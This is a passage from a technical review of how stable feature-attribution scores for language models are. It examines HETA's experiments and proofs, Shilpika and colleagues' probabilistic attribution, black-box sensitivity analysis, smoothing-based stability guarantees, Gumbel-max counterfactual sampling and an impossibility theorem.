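Pramanik and colleagues don't say whether they generated new targets at each setting, so their sweep cannot separate the effects of a different text, a different target and the method's own random numbers.

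Attention Rollout uses no logits, gradients or random numbers, so its scores stay the same if the analyst switches to a processed target or changes the random seed. DSA as defined has no random element either, yet Attention Rollout's DSA changed by 2.1% to 2.9%. Apart from numerical noise, the most likely cause is a change in the text. For example, the program may have included the newly sampled answer token in the model's input.

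Attention Rollout uses neither sampled logits nor linear approximations, yet its results vary about as much as those of Integrated Gradients. This undermines Pramanik and colleagues' explanation that the baselines depend more directly on one or the other.

HETA has one advantage if the answer token changes, because the KL divergence covers the whole next-token distribution and so is the same whichever token the program draws, whereas a gradient of the drawn token's log-probability is not. This advantage comes from the choice of target and doesn't require second derivatives, so Fisher Scope, a gradient score, has it too.

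### Testing HETA's components

Pramanik and colleagues partly attribute HETA's stability to the curvature term, which they say "smooths local logit perturbations". They tested this indirectly by adding random noise to the embeddings and measuring the standard deviation of each token's score. They also rewrote sentences from active to passive voice and calculated the rank correlation between the scores of matching tokens. Both tests used Phi-3 on stories from TellMeWhy, a dataset of questions about characters' motives.

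| Version | Sensitivity to noise (lower is better) | Active–passive correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | 0.025 | 0.91 |
| KL only | 0.022 | 0.70 |
| Gate only | 0.031 | 0.72 |
| Hessian and KL, equal gates | 0.038 | 0.61 |
| Hessian and KL, no gate | 0.049 | 0.68 |
| Hessian only | 0.087 | 0.54 |

The Hessian-only version is about 3.5 times as sensitive to noise as full HETA, which is the opposite of smoothing. Part of this gap could come from scale, because doubling every score also doubles its standard deviation. But the Hessian-only version also has the worst rank correlation, which scale does not affect.

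The table's rows for a uniform gate and for no gate should show the same correlation, because giving every token the same gate multiplies all scores by the same constant and leaves their ranking unchanged. But the correlations are 0.61 and 0.68, and the reported standard deviation across runs is below 0.04. HETA's random signs could cause some of the difference, but Pramanik and colleagues do not discuss it.

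In the smaller decoding sweep, however, removing the Hessian made the metrics less stable. The average change rose from 0.8% to 1.6%. Removing the KL term raised it to 1.8%, and removing the gate to 2.1%.

Lower metric values may explain much of this. On GPT-J, removing the gate cuts Soft-NC from 9.78 to 4.31 and DSA from 4.70 to 1.68. The same absolute change would then be 2.3 times as large as a percentage of Soft-NC and 2.8 times as large as a percentage of DSA, compared with the reported 2.6-fold increase from 0.8% to 2.1%. Pramanik and colleagues do not report Soft-NC or DSA for HETA without the Hessian, so the same calculation isn't possible there. Combining several terms may also reduce variation if their errors partly cancel.

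There is better evidence that the Hessian improves accuracy. When Pramanik and colleagues replaced the Hessian with squared gradients, a deletion measure fell from 0.61 to 0.52, and the time for 1,000 texts fell from 455 to 240 seconds.

These times are hard to reconcile with the method as described. Masking each of 512 tokens in 1,000 texts takes 512,000 forward passes, or about 1,100 per second over the reported 455 seconds. A pass through a 6-billion-parameter model takes about 6 trillion arithmetic operations for 512 tokens, so the total is nearly 7,000 trillion per second. The single A100 processor used for the experiments has a peak of 312 trillion per second for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. Reusing the computation for tokens before the masked one would save only about half, and this estimate does not include the Hessian. The paper also gives the same 455 seconds for texts of 1,024 tokens.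 The program must have used a shortcut missing from the description, or much shorter texts. The published code should show what the program computed.

### The patching test

In a separate test of faithfulness, Pramanik and colleagues replaced the information that the target position received from highly ranked tokens with information from a reference run. They then measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct next token. These are the results for GPT-J over 2,000 examples:

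| Method | Rank correlation with the measured effects | Fall in log-probability after patching the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| HETA | 0.78 | 0.143 |
| Causal tracing | 0.62 | 0.105 |
| HETA without the gate | 0.53 | 0.089 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.49 | 0.081 |
| Token gradients | 0.41 | 0.067 |

Causal tracing ranks tokens by the effects of interventions alone. The order was the same on Llama 3.1 70B, where the correlation was 0.75 for HETA and 0.40 for token gradients. A fall of 0.143 means the target's probability dropped by about 13%, compared with about 6% for token gradients.

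HETA scores clearly higher than plain gradients here, but most of the difference comes from the gate. Without the gate, HETA still has its Hessian and KL terms but scores only 0.53. The test may favour the gate, because the test replaces information on its way to the target position and the gate estimates how much information takes that path. Deletion tests favour deletion methods for a similar reason. The comparison also leaves out Integrated Gradients, hidden-state matching and ContextCite, so it doesn't rank the three kinds of score whose stability is in question.

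### Averaging over every possible replacement

In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) generate a response, fix it, and rescore it for all further calculations. The decoding settings can therefore affect the scores only by changing which response is generated.

Their score doesn't delete the prompt token or choose a substitute. It averages over every token in the vocabulary that could have stood in its place. Let $r$ be the response, $p$ the prompt and $p^{(v)}$ the prompt with token $v$ at position $i$. The score is

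$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_v B_i(v)\, P(r \mid p^{(v)})}$$

The weight $B_i(v)$ is the probability of $v$ at position $i$ given the rest of the prompt. Language models predict only from left to right, so Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule to include the words that come afterwards:

$$B_i(v) \propto P(v \mid p_{<i})\; P(p_{>i} \mid p_{<i}, v)$$

Here $p_{<i}$ is the part of the prompt before position $i$ and $p_{>i}$ is the part after it. A replacement gets a high weight if it fits the text before it and makes the text after it likely.

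Suppose a slot in the prompt contains "lawyer", and "plumber" is the only other word that fits. The response has a probability of 0.4 with "lawyer" and 0.1 with "plumber". If both words are equally likely in that slot, the response's average probability is 0.25 and "lawyer" scores log(0.4/0.25) = 0.47. If the rest of the prompt makes "lawyer" 95% likely, the average is 0.385 and the score is only 0.04, even though swapping the words would change the response's probability by the same amount.

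The score for any token has an upper limit of $-\log B_i$, because the average in the denominator includes the original token with weight $B_i$ and so is at least $B_i P(r \mid p)$. For a token that is 95% predictable, the limit is 0.05. As with ReAGent's substitutes, a low score may mean that the token is predictable from the rest of the prompt, even if the model relies on that token. A negative score means that replacing the token would, on average, make the response more likely.

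Shilpika and colleagues scored seven prompts with eight small models, from GPT-2 (137 million parameters) to Qwen3 (1.7 billion). For each prompt and model, they explained one greedy response and one top-p response. They chose the top-p response by sampling 500 times and taking the most frequent result. When the two responses match, their scores must also match, apart from numerical noise.

Shilpika and colleagues found similar overall patterns for greedy and top-p responses. Tokens with scores near zero were mostly easy to guess from the rest of the prompt, except in the older GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models. They also compared their score with five others, including gradient × input, LIME and ReAGent, on six of the models. For both kinds of response, their score was usually better than the others or close to them on four faithfulness measures. They don't report how much each method's token scores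 differed between the two responses, so their results can't be used to rank the methods by stability.

Shilpika and colleagues tested how the scores for a fixed response relate to what the model generates. They replaced each prompt token with its most likely alternatives, which together covered 90% of the probability, and generated new responses. Replacing tokens with scores far from zero produced more varied responses and fewer exact repeats of the original, under both greedy and top-p decoding.

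In one example, a prompt about the Cassini space probe began with "Passage", which Llama 3.2 1B split into two tokens. The second token, "age", had a negative score, and the model's preferred replacement was "entence". The original answer began with "1997?" and continued with confused remarks about the sentence. When Shilpika and colleagues changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the answer began with "The answer is 1997". Even the nonsense word "Passentence" produced the same improvement.

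The method takes a lot of computation because it runs the model once for every vocabulary entry at every prompt position. Shilpika and colleagues suggest limiting the sum to the most likely replacements, which would save time but leave out part of the distribution. They also found that GPUs can return slightly different log-probabilities for the same text, since parallel additions may happen in a different order. They therefore used deterministic algorithms and stricter precision settings, which slow the calculation.

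### When the sampler is part of the system

Some users only have access to a model's written responses. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, measure how a prompt token affects the distribution of these responses. Their method, distribution-based sensitivity analysis, works as follows:

1. Sample several responses to the original prompt.
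2. Replace one token with a near neighbour, a token whose embedding is close to the original's, and sample several responses to the new prompt.
3. Encode all responses as vectors with an embedding model, so that differently worded answers with the same meaning end up close together.
4. Compare the two sets, and test whether they differ by more than chance would explain.
5. Repeat this for other near neighbours and average the results.

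The comparison uses the energy distance. With $y$ and $y'$ for responses to the original and changed prompts, and $d$ for the distance between two response vectors, it is

$$E = 2\,\overline{d(y, y')} - \overline{d(y_1, y_2)} - \overline{d(y'_1, y'_2)}$$

where the bars are averages over pairs. The first term measures how far apart the two sets are, and the others subtract the variation within each set.

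Subtracting this variation removes most of the bias that affects methods based on single new responses. In the earlier example with "travel", "golf" and "hiking", a token with no effect had an average leave-one-out score of 0.49. If the distance is 0 for the same word and 1 for different words, that token's average energy distance is $0.98/n$ for $n$ responses per prompt, or 0.049 for 20 responses. It is above zero because the averages within each set include pairs that compare a response with itself.

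The result still depends on the temperature, as it should, because the user is asking how the whole system responds, including its sampler. A higher temperature makes the two response distributions more alike. If replacing "lawyer" changes the logits as deleting it did in the earlier example, the energy distance with many samples is 0.68 at τ = 0.5, 0.23 at τ = 1 and 0.06 at τ = 2.

Rauba and colleagues compared word rankings across seven models on a clinical prompt. The correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, and the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was only 0.14. This may mean the models rely on different words, but noisy rankings would also lower the correlations. Comparing two independent sets of samples from the same model would show how much of the disagreement is noise. The correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stabilized as the number of samples increased, which suggests that small samples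 are unreliable.

In another clinical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect. Rauba and colleagues treat this as confirmation that the model is stable, but the result does not establish stability by itself, because a test with few samples can easily miss a real effect.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better test of HETA's claim would compare the token scores directly and change one thing at a time. It would first run each method several times on the same text with the same random seed, to measure the numerical noise that Shilpika and colleagues describe. It would then change only the decoding settings and rescore the same text under the raw distribution. Any change in the scores beyond the noise would reveal a programming error, such as a library that generates a new target without the user noticing.

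Three further conditions would then isolate the possible causes. The table shows which methods' scores should change in each:

| What changes | What stays fixed | Integrated Gradients | Hidden-state matching | ContextCite | HETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The method's random numbers | Text and raw target | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Decoding settings in a processed target | Text and random numbers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
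| The generated text | Raw target and random numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For the processed target, the experiment should vary temperature before adding top-k or top-p, because truncation can make a log-probability infinite after an ablation.

When the generated text changes, the analyst should compare scores only for the prompt tokens, since these are the same in every run. Rank correlations and the overlap between the top five tokens would show whether the explanation has changed. The differences between settings should also be larger than the differences between responses sampled at a single setting.

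One set of responses can serve for many settings. The analyst samples responses $y_j$ from the raw distribution, computes each raw score $A_i(y_j)$ once, and estimates the average at setting $s$ by

$$\bar{A}_i(s) \approx \frac{\sum_j w_j A_i(y_j)}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{P_s(y_j)}{P_{\text{raw}}(y_j)}$$

In the example, the weights for τ = 0.5 are 1.30 for candidate A, 0.48 for B and 0.18 for C. For long responses, a few very large weights can dominate the estimate, so the analyst would need to draw new samples for each setting.

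The comparison should also include a gradient score that covers the whole next-token distribution, such as Fisher Scope. If HETA's rankings vary less than those of Integrated Gradients but no less than Fisher Scope's, its stability probably comes from the choice of target. If HETA's rankings vary less than both, rerunning it without the Hessian would show whether curvature is responsible.

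## Which stability guarantees can be proved

An experiment measures how much scores vary for the models, texts and settings tested, while a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. For example, rescoring a fixed text with a deterministic method gives the same scores at every decoding setting. The other guarantees allow something besides the decoding settings to change, but they are weaker and harder to obtain.

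| What may change | What the proof limits | Main assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The logits | A gradient score | Logit gradients stay the same | One extra pass per context token |
| The embeddings | A smoothed gradient score | Gradients have a known maximum length | Dozens of backward passes |
| The tokens added to a selected set | The model's prediction | A smoothed model, or random sampling of the additions | 64 to 150 model runs |
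| The sampled continuation | The error of an average score | Scores have known limits | One attribution per continuation |

### Changed logits

Numerical noise can make two computers return slightly different logits for the same text, and some services let users add a fixed bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Suppose the logits change from $z$ to $z + \delta$ while their gradients stay the same. This assumption is exact for a fixed bias, because the derivative of a constant is zero, and approximate for numerical noise.

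For one context token, let $g_v$ be its gradient × input score when the target is the logit of candidate $v$. The earlier temperature formula then gives its score for the log-probability of $y$ as

$$A = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(g_y - \sum_v p_\tau(v)\, g_v\Big)$$

The logits enter this formula only through the probabilities. If they move steadily from $z$ to $z + \delta$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the average of the $g_v$ changes at the rate

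$$\frac{d}{dt}\sum_v p_\tau(v)\, g_v = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\text{Cov}(\delta, g)$$

where the covariance is over the candidates with their current probabilities. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and a standard deviation cannot exceed the largest absolute value. With $\|\delta\|_\infty$ for the largest change in any logit, the score moves by at most

$$|A' - A| \leq \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty\, \max_v |g_v|}{\tau^2}$$

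One factor of 1/τ comes from the score and the other from the softmax.

A standard deviation also cannot exceed half the distance between the largest and smallest values, which gives a tighter bound:

$$|A' - A| \leq \frac{(\max \delta - \min \delta)\,(\max g - \min g)}{4\tau^2}$$

The tighter bound is zero when all logits move by the same amount, as it should be.

In the earlier example with candidates A, B and C, the logits are (2, 1, 0), and the values of $g$ are (1, 0, 1) for token 1 and (1, 1, −3) for token 2. With A as the target and changes of up to 0.1 in each logit, the results are:

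| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score at τ = 1 | 0.245 | 0.360 |
| First bound on the change | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| Tighter bound | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| Largest actual change | 0.039 | 0.071 |
| Score at τ = 0.5 | 0.235 | 0.127 |
| Tighter bound on the change | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| Largest actual change | 0.096 | 0.061 |

Halving the temperature makes the bounds four times as large, but the actual change for token 2 gets smaller because C becomes very unlikely. The bounds must cover the worst case, where two leading candidates are tied and a tiny change in their logits shifts a lot of probability.

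The same derivation covers a change of temperature from τ to τ′. After multiplication by the temperature, the score can move by at most

$$\Big|\frac{1}{\tau'} - \frac{1}{\tau}\Big|\,\frac{(\max z - \min z)(\max g - \min g)}{4}$$

When τ drops from 1 to 0.5, the limit on the change for token 2 is 2, while the actual change is 0.30. The highest and lowest logits are much further apart in a real vocabulary, so this limit will usually be too loose to be useful.

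An ablation score depends less strongly on τ. Adding the same bias δ to the logits in both runs changes each log-probability's normalising term by an amount between $\min\delta/\tau$ and $\max\delta/\tau$, so the difference between the full and the shortened context changes by at most $2\|\delta\|_\infty/\tau$. If each logit changes by at most 0.1, this limit is 0.2 at τ = 1 and 0.4 at τ = 0.5 for every token. The limit doubles if the logits change differently in the two runs.

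The gradient bounds require $g_v$ for every candidate in the vocabulary. Forward-mode differentiation, which computes derivatives alongside the forward computation, gives all of these in one pass per context token. None of the bounds in this part holds if the change affects which tokens top-k or top-p keeps.

### Changed embeddings

A plain gradient can jump when the input barely changes. For a single ReLU, the slope is 0 at −0.05 and 1 at 0.05. SmoothGrad reduces such jumps by adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the gradients:

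$$\bar{g}(X) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\, \nabla f(X + \varepsilon)$$

Each entry of ε comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Agarwal and colleagues proved in 2021 that this averaging makes the score Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most a constant times the change in the input.

A bound of this kind follows from the overlap between two clouds of noise. Moving the input by a step Δ moves the centre of the cloud. If Δ is short compared with σ, the two averages include almost the same points with almost the same weights. For normal noise, the weights differ by at most $0.8\,\|\Delta\|/\sigma$ in total. If no gradient is longer than $L$, then

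$$\|\bar{g}(X + \Delta) - \bar{g}(X)\| \leq 0.8\,\frac{L\,\|\Delta\|}{\sigma}$$

For the ReLU with σ = 0.5, moving the input from −0.05 to 0.05 raises the smoothed slope from 0.46 to 0.54. This change of 0.08 is half the 0.16 that the bound allows.

The guarantee applies to the exact average over all possible noise. An average of 50 noisy gradients still jumps, by 0.02 each time in this example, and takes 50 forward and backward passes to compute. For gradient × input, the bound is the original bound multiplied by the length of the embedding, plus a term of up to $L\|\Delta\|$.

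The maximum length $L$ is hard to obtain for a language model. A normalisation layer divides by the size of its input, so its gradient becomes very large when that input is small. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) note that a model's Lipschitz constant is often intractable to compute and difficult to approximate.

Even with a known $L$, the bound is of little use when one word replaces another. Two gradients of length at most $L$ differ by at most $2L$ anyway, so the bound adds information only when the replacement moves the embedding by less than about 2.5σ. For an embedding with 4,096 entries, a typical noise vector is about 64σ long, so for the bound to be informative, the noise would have to move each embedding about 26 times as far as the word replacement does. The resulting scores would be stable, but they would mostly reflect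 how the model responds to vectors that don't correspond to any word.

Adding more noise always improves the stability bound, even if it makes the scores less faithful. For example, the ReLU's true slope at −0.05 is 0, but smoothing gives 0.46, which is the slope of the averaged function at that point.

### HETA's guarantees

Pramanik and colleagues give a stability guarantee for HETA in Lemma A2.3. It concerns a small change Δ to the embedding of token $i$ and claims that the token's score changes by at most

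$$(\beta C_S + \gamma L_{\text{KL}})\,\|\Delta\|$$

The constant $C_S$ bounds how fast the curvature term $S_i$ can change, and $L_{\text{KL}}$ does the same for the KL term $I_i$. The proof bounds the changes in these two terms and then multiplies by the gate $M_i$, which is at most 1. But the gate also depends on the embedding, through the attention weights and value vectors.

With primes for the values after the change, the full difference is

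$$A'_i - A_i = M'_i\,\big[\beta(S'_i - S_i) + \gamma(I'_i - I_i)\big] + (M'_i - M_i)(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

The proof covers the first part and omits the second.

A simple model without normalisation layers shows that the omission matters. Suppose token $i$'s embedding has two entries, and only the first affects the output. The second feeds a value vector that an attention head writes to a part of the hidden state that the output matrix ignores. Changing the second entry then leaves $S_i$ and $I_i$ unchanged, but it changes the gate, which depends on the size of the value vector. If that size is 100 times the second entry, and the other tokens contribute 1 in total, raising the entry from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the gate from 1/2 to 2/3 and increases the score by a third.

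If the factor is 10,000 instead of 100, a change of 0.0001 has the same effect. Neither $C_S$ nor $L_{\text{KL}}$ depends on this factor, so the lemma is false as stated. Also assuming that the gate is Lipschitz with constant $L_M$ would repair the lemma but add a term, $L_M\|\Delta\|(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$.

The repaired lemma would still cover only token $i$'s own score. Because the gates add up to 1, changing one changes others, so the lemma does not guarantee a stable ranking. It also covers changes to embeddings, not decoding settings, so it cannot support the claim that HETA is unusually stable when those settings change.

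Pramanik and colleagues do include the change in the gate in their approximation theorem, Theorem A2.6. By default, they replace the Hessian with a rank-64 approximation and process the text in overlapping windows of 512 tokens. The theorem bounds the resulting error by the sum of three terms, which account for attention paths that leave the window, the discarded part of the Hessian, and changes in the next-token distribution.

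The second term has the wrong constant. The proof bounds the sum of the absolute entries in a token's block of the Hessian by multiplying the block's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of an embedding. The block has $d$ rows and $Td$ columns for $T$ tokens, so the factor should be $d\sqrt{T}$. For example, with four tokens and embeddings of length 1, the block (1, 1, 1, 1) has absolute entries that add up to 4 and a Frobenius norm of 2, so the factor must be at least 2, but the proof uses 1. With 512 tokens and embeddings of length 4,096, the correct factor is about 1,450 times the one in the proof.

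The third term contains a factor of 1/μ, where μ is a minimum probability that every token in the vocabulary must have. If μ is one in a million and the probabilities shift by 0.01 in total, the term allows the KL divergence to change by 10,000, even though a KL divergence cannot exceed 13.8 with that minimum. Top-k and top-p make μ zero, so the theorem does not apply to the processed distribution.

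Theorem A2.2, on faithfulness, sets an upper limit on HETA's error in reconstructing the effect of masking several tokens. The limit equals terms that shrink with the square of the masking step minus terms that shrink only in proportion to the step. For a small enough step the limit is negative, but the error is an absolute value and cannot be negative. The proof derives the limit by subtracting HETA's scores from the error limits of other methods, but subtracting a positive number from one method's upper limit does not give a valid upper limit for another method.

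### Adding tokens to a selected set

Some guarantees concern a set of selected tokens instead of their scores. An analyst scores the tokens, keeps the top quarter and masks the rest. If the model still makes the same prediction, the selected tokens seem to be enough to support it. The analyst may then ask whether the prediction stays the same when some of the masked tokens are unmasked.

*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) calls a selection of tokens stable if adding other tokens never changes the prediction. With $k$ of $n$ tokens selected, there are $2^{n-k}$ sets to check, so the paper uses two weaker versions. A selection is incrementally stable with radius $r$ if adding up to $r$ tokens to it never changes the prediction. It is decrementally stable with radius $r$ if removing up to $r$ unselected tokens from the full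 text never changes the prediction.

Multiplicative smoothing gives a model for which these radii are easy to prove. Let $h(K)$ be the original model's probability for some class when it receives only the tokens in $K$. The smoothed model averages over random sets $R$ that contain each token with probability λ:

$$f(K) = \mathbb{E}_R\, h(K \cap R)$$

Suppose $K$ gains one token. The model's input changes only if $R$ contains that token, which happens with probability λ. Since $h$ lies between 0 and 1, the average changes by at most λ, and adding $r$ tokens changes it by at most $\lambda r$. The leading class can lose that much while the runner-up gains as much, so the prediction stays the same as long as

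$$r < \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2\lambda}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the smoothed probabilities of the top two classes.

With λ = 1/8 and probabilities of 0.75 and 0.15, the radius is 0.6/0.25 = 2.4, so adding any two tokens is safe. Because the two probabilities can differ by at most 1, the radius at λ = 1/8 cannot exceed four, however long the text is. Guaranteeing stability for even one added token requires λ ≤ 1/2.

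A small λ leaves the model with very little text. If the analyst selects 10 of 40 tokens and λ is 1/8, each run of the model receives 1.25 tokens on average. Xue and colleagues therefore trained their models for five more epochs on randomly masked inputs. Accuracy still fell as λ decreased. It fell less for an image transformer and for RoBERTa, used to classify the sentiment of tweets, than for an older type of image network.

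An exact average over independent random sets would take $2^n$ runs. The proof does not need independence, so Xue and colleagues use dependent sets, which require fewer runs. In effect, they give each token a random position on a circle and keep the tokens under a window that covers a share λ of the circle. With 64 equally spaced window positions, each token falls under the window in exactly a share λ of the runs, so 64 runs give the exact average. They report that 16 runs also work well.

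Ordinary smoothing would not work here because it adds noise to the mask. The noise changes the zero for an absent token to a nonzero value, so the model receives information about a token that should be hidden.

These guarantees cover the prediction, not the individual scores. Scores of (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49, 0.48) select the same two tokens and so get the same radius. For removals from the full text, the formula uses the gap on the full text and doesn't include the selection, so the radius is the same for every attribution method, even one that picks tokens at random, provided that the selected tokens stay in place. The guarantees apply to the smoothed model, whose predictions may differ from the original model's.

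The same proof would work for next-token probabilities, raw or processed. The radius can then depend on temperature. Suppose runs on three random sets give two candidates the probabilities (0.6, 0.4), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7). The averages are 0.5 and 0.5, so the radius is zero. As the temperature approaches 0, each run puts all its probability on its top candidate, and the averages become 2/3 and 1/3. With λ = 1/8, the radius rises to 1.33, which guarantees one token.

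### Estimating stability by sampling

Jin and colleagues define soft stability, which measures how many additions change the prediction rather than whether any do. For a selection $K$ and a radius $r$, the stability rate is the share of all possible additions of up to $r$ tokens that leave the prediction unchanged. A rate of 1 is equivalent to the earlier incremental stability, which they call hard stability.

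To estimate the rate, they draw $N$ additions at random, run the model on each and count how often the prediction stays the same. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded measurements is likely to be from its true value. Here it guarantees an error of at most ε, with probability at least $1 - \eta$, if

$$N \geq \frac{\log(2/\eta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For ε = η = 0.1 this is log(20)/0.02 = 149.8, so 150 runs are enough. Reducing ε and η to 0.05 takes 738 runs. The length of the text doesn't matter. The type of model doesn't matter either, because the method needs only the model's predictions.

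A shorter calculation applies when all the sampled additions leave the prediction unchanged. If more than a share ε of the additions changed the prediction, the chance of drawing none of them in $N$ samples would be below $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For ε = η = 0.1, only 22 draws are needed to bring this chance below η. If 150 draws all leave the prediction unchanged, the analyst can be 90% confident that at most about 1.5% of additions change it. Jin and colleagues present this as a way to certify hard stability, but hard stability allows no exceptions, so only an exhaustive check or a proof about the model can establish it.

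Sampling all additions with equal probability gives most of the weight to the largest ones. If 10 of 40 tokens are selected, there are 31,931 ways to add up to four of the others, and 86% of them add exactly four. Only 30 add a single token, so a sample of 150 will usually contain none of those. Jin and colleagues mention that one could instead estimate a separate rate for each number of added tokens and take the lowest. That would address the problem but would require a separate sample for each number.

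The RoBERTa tests used 10,653 short texts from six tasks, such as detecting irony and hate speech, and selected the top quarter of tokens. LIME and SHAP gave clearly more stable selections than the gradient-based methods for images, but the differences were less clear for RoBERTa. Multiplicative smoothing was sometimes competitive on RoBERTa for small radii, but only with λ = 1/8.

Jin and colleagues also found that milder smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, generally made predictions more stable, and more so for RoBERTa than for the image transformer. They tested this with randomly selected tokens, so the improvement came from the model rather than a better attribution. Smoothing multiplies the effect of any interaction between $k$ tokens by $\lambda^k$. At λ = 0.5, an effect that needs three tokens together shrinks to an eighth, while the separate effect of one token shrinks only to a half.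 The smoothed model is therefore closer to a sum of separate effects and easier for a linear method to explain.

Neither Jin and colleagues nor Xue and colleagues tested a model that generates text. For such a model, an analyst could use the most likely next token as the prediction. Temperature, top-k and top-p never change the most likely token, so the stability rate for a fixed text would not depend on them. A repetition penalty could change that token.

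### Averaging over sampled continuations

When the decoding settings change the generated text, the average score over continuations changes too. Hoeffding's inequality shows how precisely $n$ independent samples measure that average at one setting. If every score lies in [−1, 1], then with probability at least $1 - \eta$ the error for one context token is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\eta)}{n}}$$

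For $n$ = 100 and 95% confidence, this is √(2 × 3.689/100), or about 0.27. An error of at most 0.05 would take 2,952 continuations, each with its own attribution.

The guarantee weakens when the analyst needs several results at once. The error limit rises to 0.36 when it must hold for all 18 tokens of the Dave prompt together. It is 0.38 for one token's difference between two temperatures, with 100 continuations at each. An analyst who sees a difference of 0.3 between τ = 0.2 and τ = 0.9 therefore cannot use this guarantee alone to rule out sampling noise.

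Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible spread, with half the scores at −1 and half at 1. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the usual approximate 95% margin for 100 continuations is only 0.04. This margin is more useful in practice, but it is not a guarantee for every distribution of scores. Gradient scores of log-probabilities have no natural limits, so the analyst must scale or clip them before applying Hoeffding's inequality. Dividing each continuation's scores by the sum of their absolute values puts them in [−1, 1].

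A different bound limits how far the true average can move between two settings. If the distributions over continuations are $P_s$ and $P_{s'}$, and all scores lie in [−1, 1], then

$$|\bar{A}_i(s) - \bar{A}_i(s')| \leq \sum_y |P_s(y) - P_{s'}(y)|$$

For the three-word example, changing the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes the probabilities by 0.40 in total, so no average score can change by more than that. Top-p sampling at 0.9 removes at most a tenth of the probability and spreads it over the remaining tokens, so it can change the average score for a one-token continuation by at most 0.2.

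The bound becomes less useful as the number of tokens grows. Two samplers that agree on each token with probability 0.9 produce the same 25 tokens with probability of only 0.07. The bound for top-p then rises to 1.86, close to the largest possible difference of 2.

### Reusing the random noise after an ablation

Ablation methods that compare newly sampled responses can give a high score to a token that has no effect, as in the earlier example, where the average score was 0.49. Reusing the randomness of the first draw avoids this.

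The Gumbel-max method makes such reuse possible. The program draws one random number $G_v$ for each candidate from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and chooses the candidate with the highest value of

$$\frac{z_v}{\tau} + G_v$$

This gives exactly the same probabilities as the softmax. After an ablation, the program computes new logits $z'_v$, keeps the old $G_v$ and chooses again. If the logits don't change, neither does the choice, so an irrelevant token scores exactly zero.

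Oberst and Sontag showed in 2019 that this method has a property that they call counterfactual stability. If the first choice was $y$, the second can be another candidate $v$ only if the change made $v$ more likely relative to $y$. To prove it, write down the two conditions:

$$\frac{z_y}{\tau} + G_y \geq \frac{z_v}{\tau} + G_v \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{z'_v}{\tau} + G_v > \frac{z'_y}{\tau} + G_y$$

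Adding them cancels the noise and leaves $z'_v - z_v > z'_y - z_y$, so the logit of $v$ rose by more than that of $y$, or fell by less.

Suppose again that deleting "lawyer" changes the logits of "travel", "golf" and "hiking" from (2, 1, 0) to (0, 0.5, 0). The changes are −2, −0.5 and 0. With shared noise at τ = 1, the pairs of choices have these probabilities:

| First choice | "travel" after deletion | "golf" after deletion | "hiking" after deletion |
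|---|---|---|---|
| "travel" | 0.274 | 0.221 | 0.171 |
| "golf" | 0 | 0.231 | 0.014 |
| "hiking" | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |

If the model first chose "hiking", it always chooses "hiking" again, because deleting "lawyer" made every other word less likely relative to "hiking". The choices before and after the deletion match 60% of the time, compared with 32% for independent draws. No method that preserves both distributions can exceed 61%, so almost all of the remaining mismatches are due to the effect of "lawyer".

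A language model samples each token from a softmax, so the method applies at every step. It can also link two temperatures by using the same noise for both. Lowering the temperature can then replace a token only with one that has a higher logit. In the three-word example, the choices at τ = 1 and τ = 0.5 match 80% of the time, compared with 61% for independent draws. Sharing the noise would therefore reduce random variation in the text when an experiment compares attributions at two temperatures.

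Fixing the random seed does not guarantee counterfactual stability. Some samplers divide the interval between 0 and 1 among the candidates in a fixed order, then draw one number from it. If the order is "travel", "hiking", "golf", a draw of 0.7 gives "hiking" before the deletion and "golf" after it, even though the deletion made "hiking" more likely relative to "golf".

The property holds at each step as long as the preceding text is the same. After the first different token, later choices reflect the changed context as well as the ablation. If each token had an 80% chance of matching, fewer than 1% of 25-token responses would remain identical. The method also needs the logits, or at least control over the sampler, so it cannot be used with models that return only text.

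Shared noise can be used to reduce variation without assuming anything about how the model "really" samples. Such an assumption is needed for stronger claims, such as that this particular response would have contained "golf" without "lawyer", because other ways of sharing randomness give the same probabilities for each prompt on its own but different pairs of responses.

### Stable scores can still be uninformative

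*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* treats the use of a score as a test. The user looks at a feature's score and decides which of two behaviours the model has near the input, for example whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when the model has the first. Both are worst cases over all models in the class. The theorem is that

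$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

Tossing a coin achieves a total of 1 without looking at the model.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP are.
- The baseline gives some weight to values of the feature outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The class of models includes functions that have either behaviour in that neighbourhood and continue outside it in two linear pieces. Networks with ReLU functions meet this condition if they are large enough.

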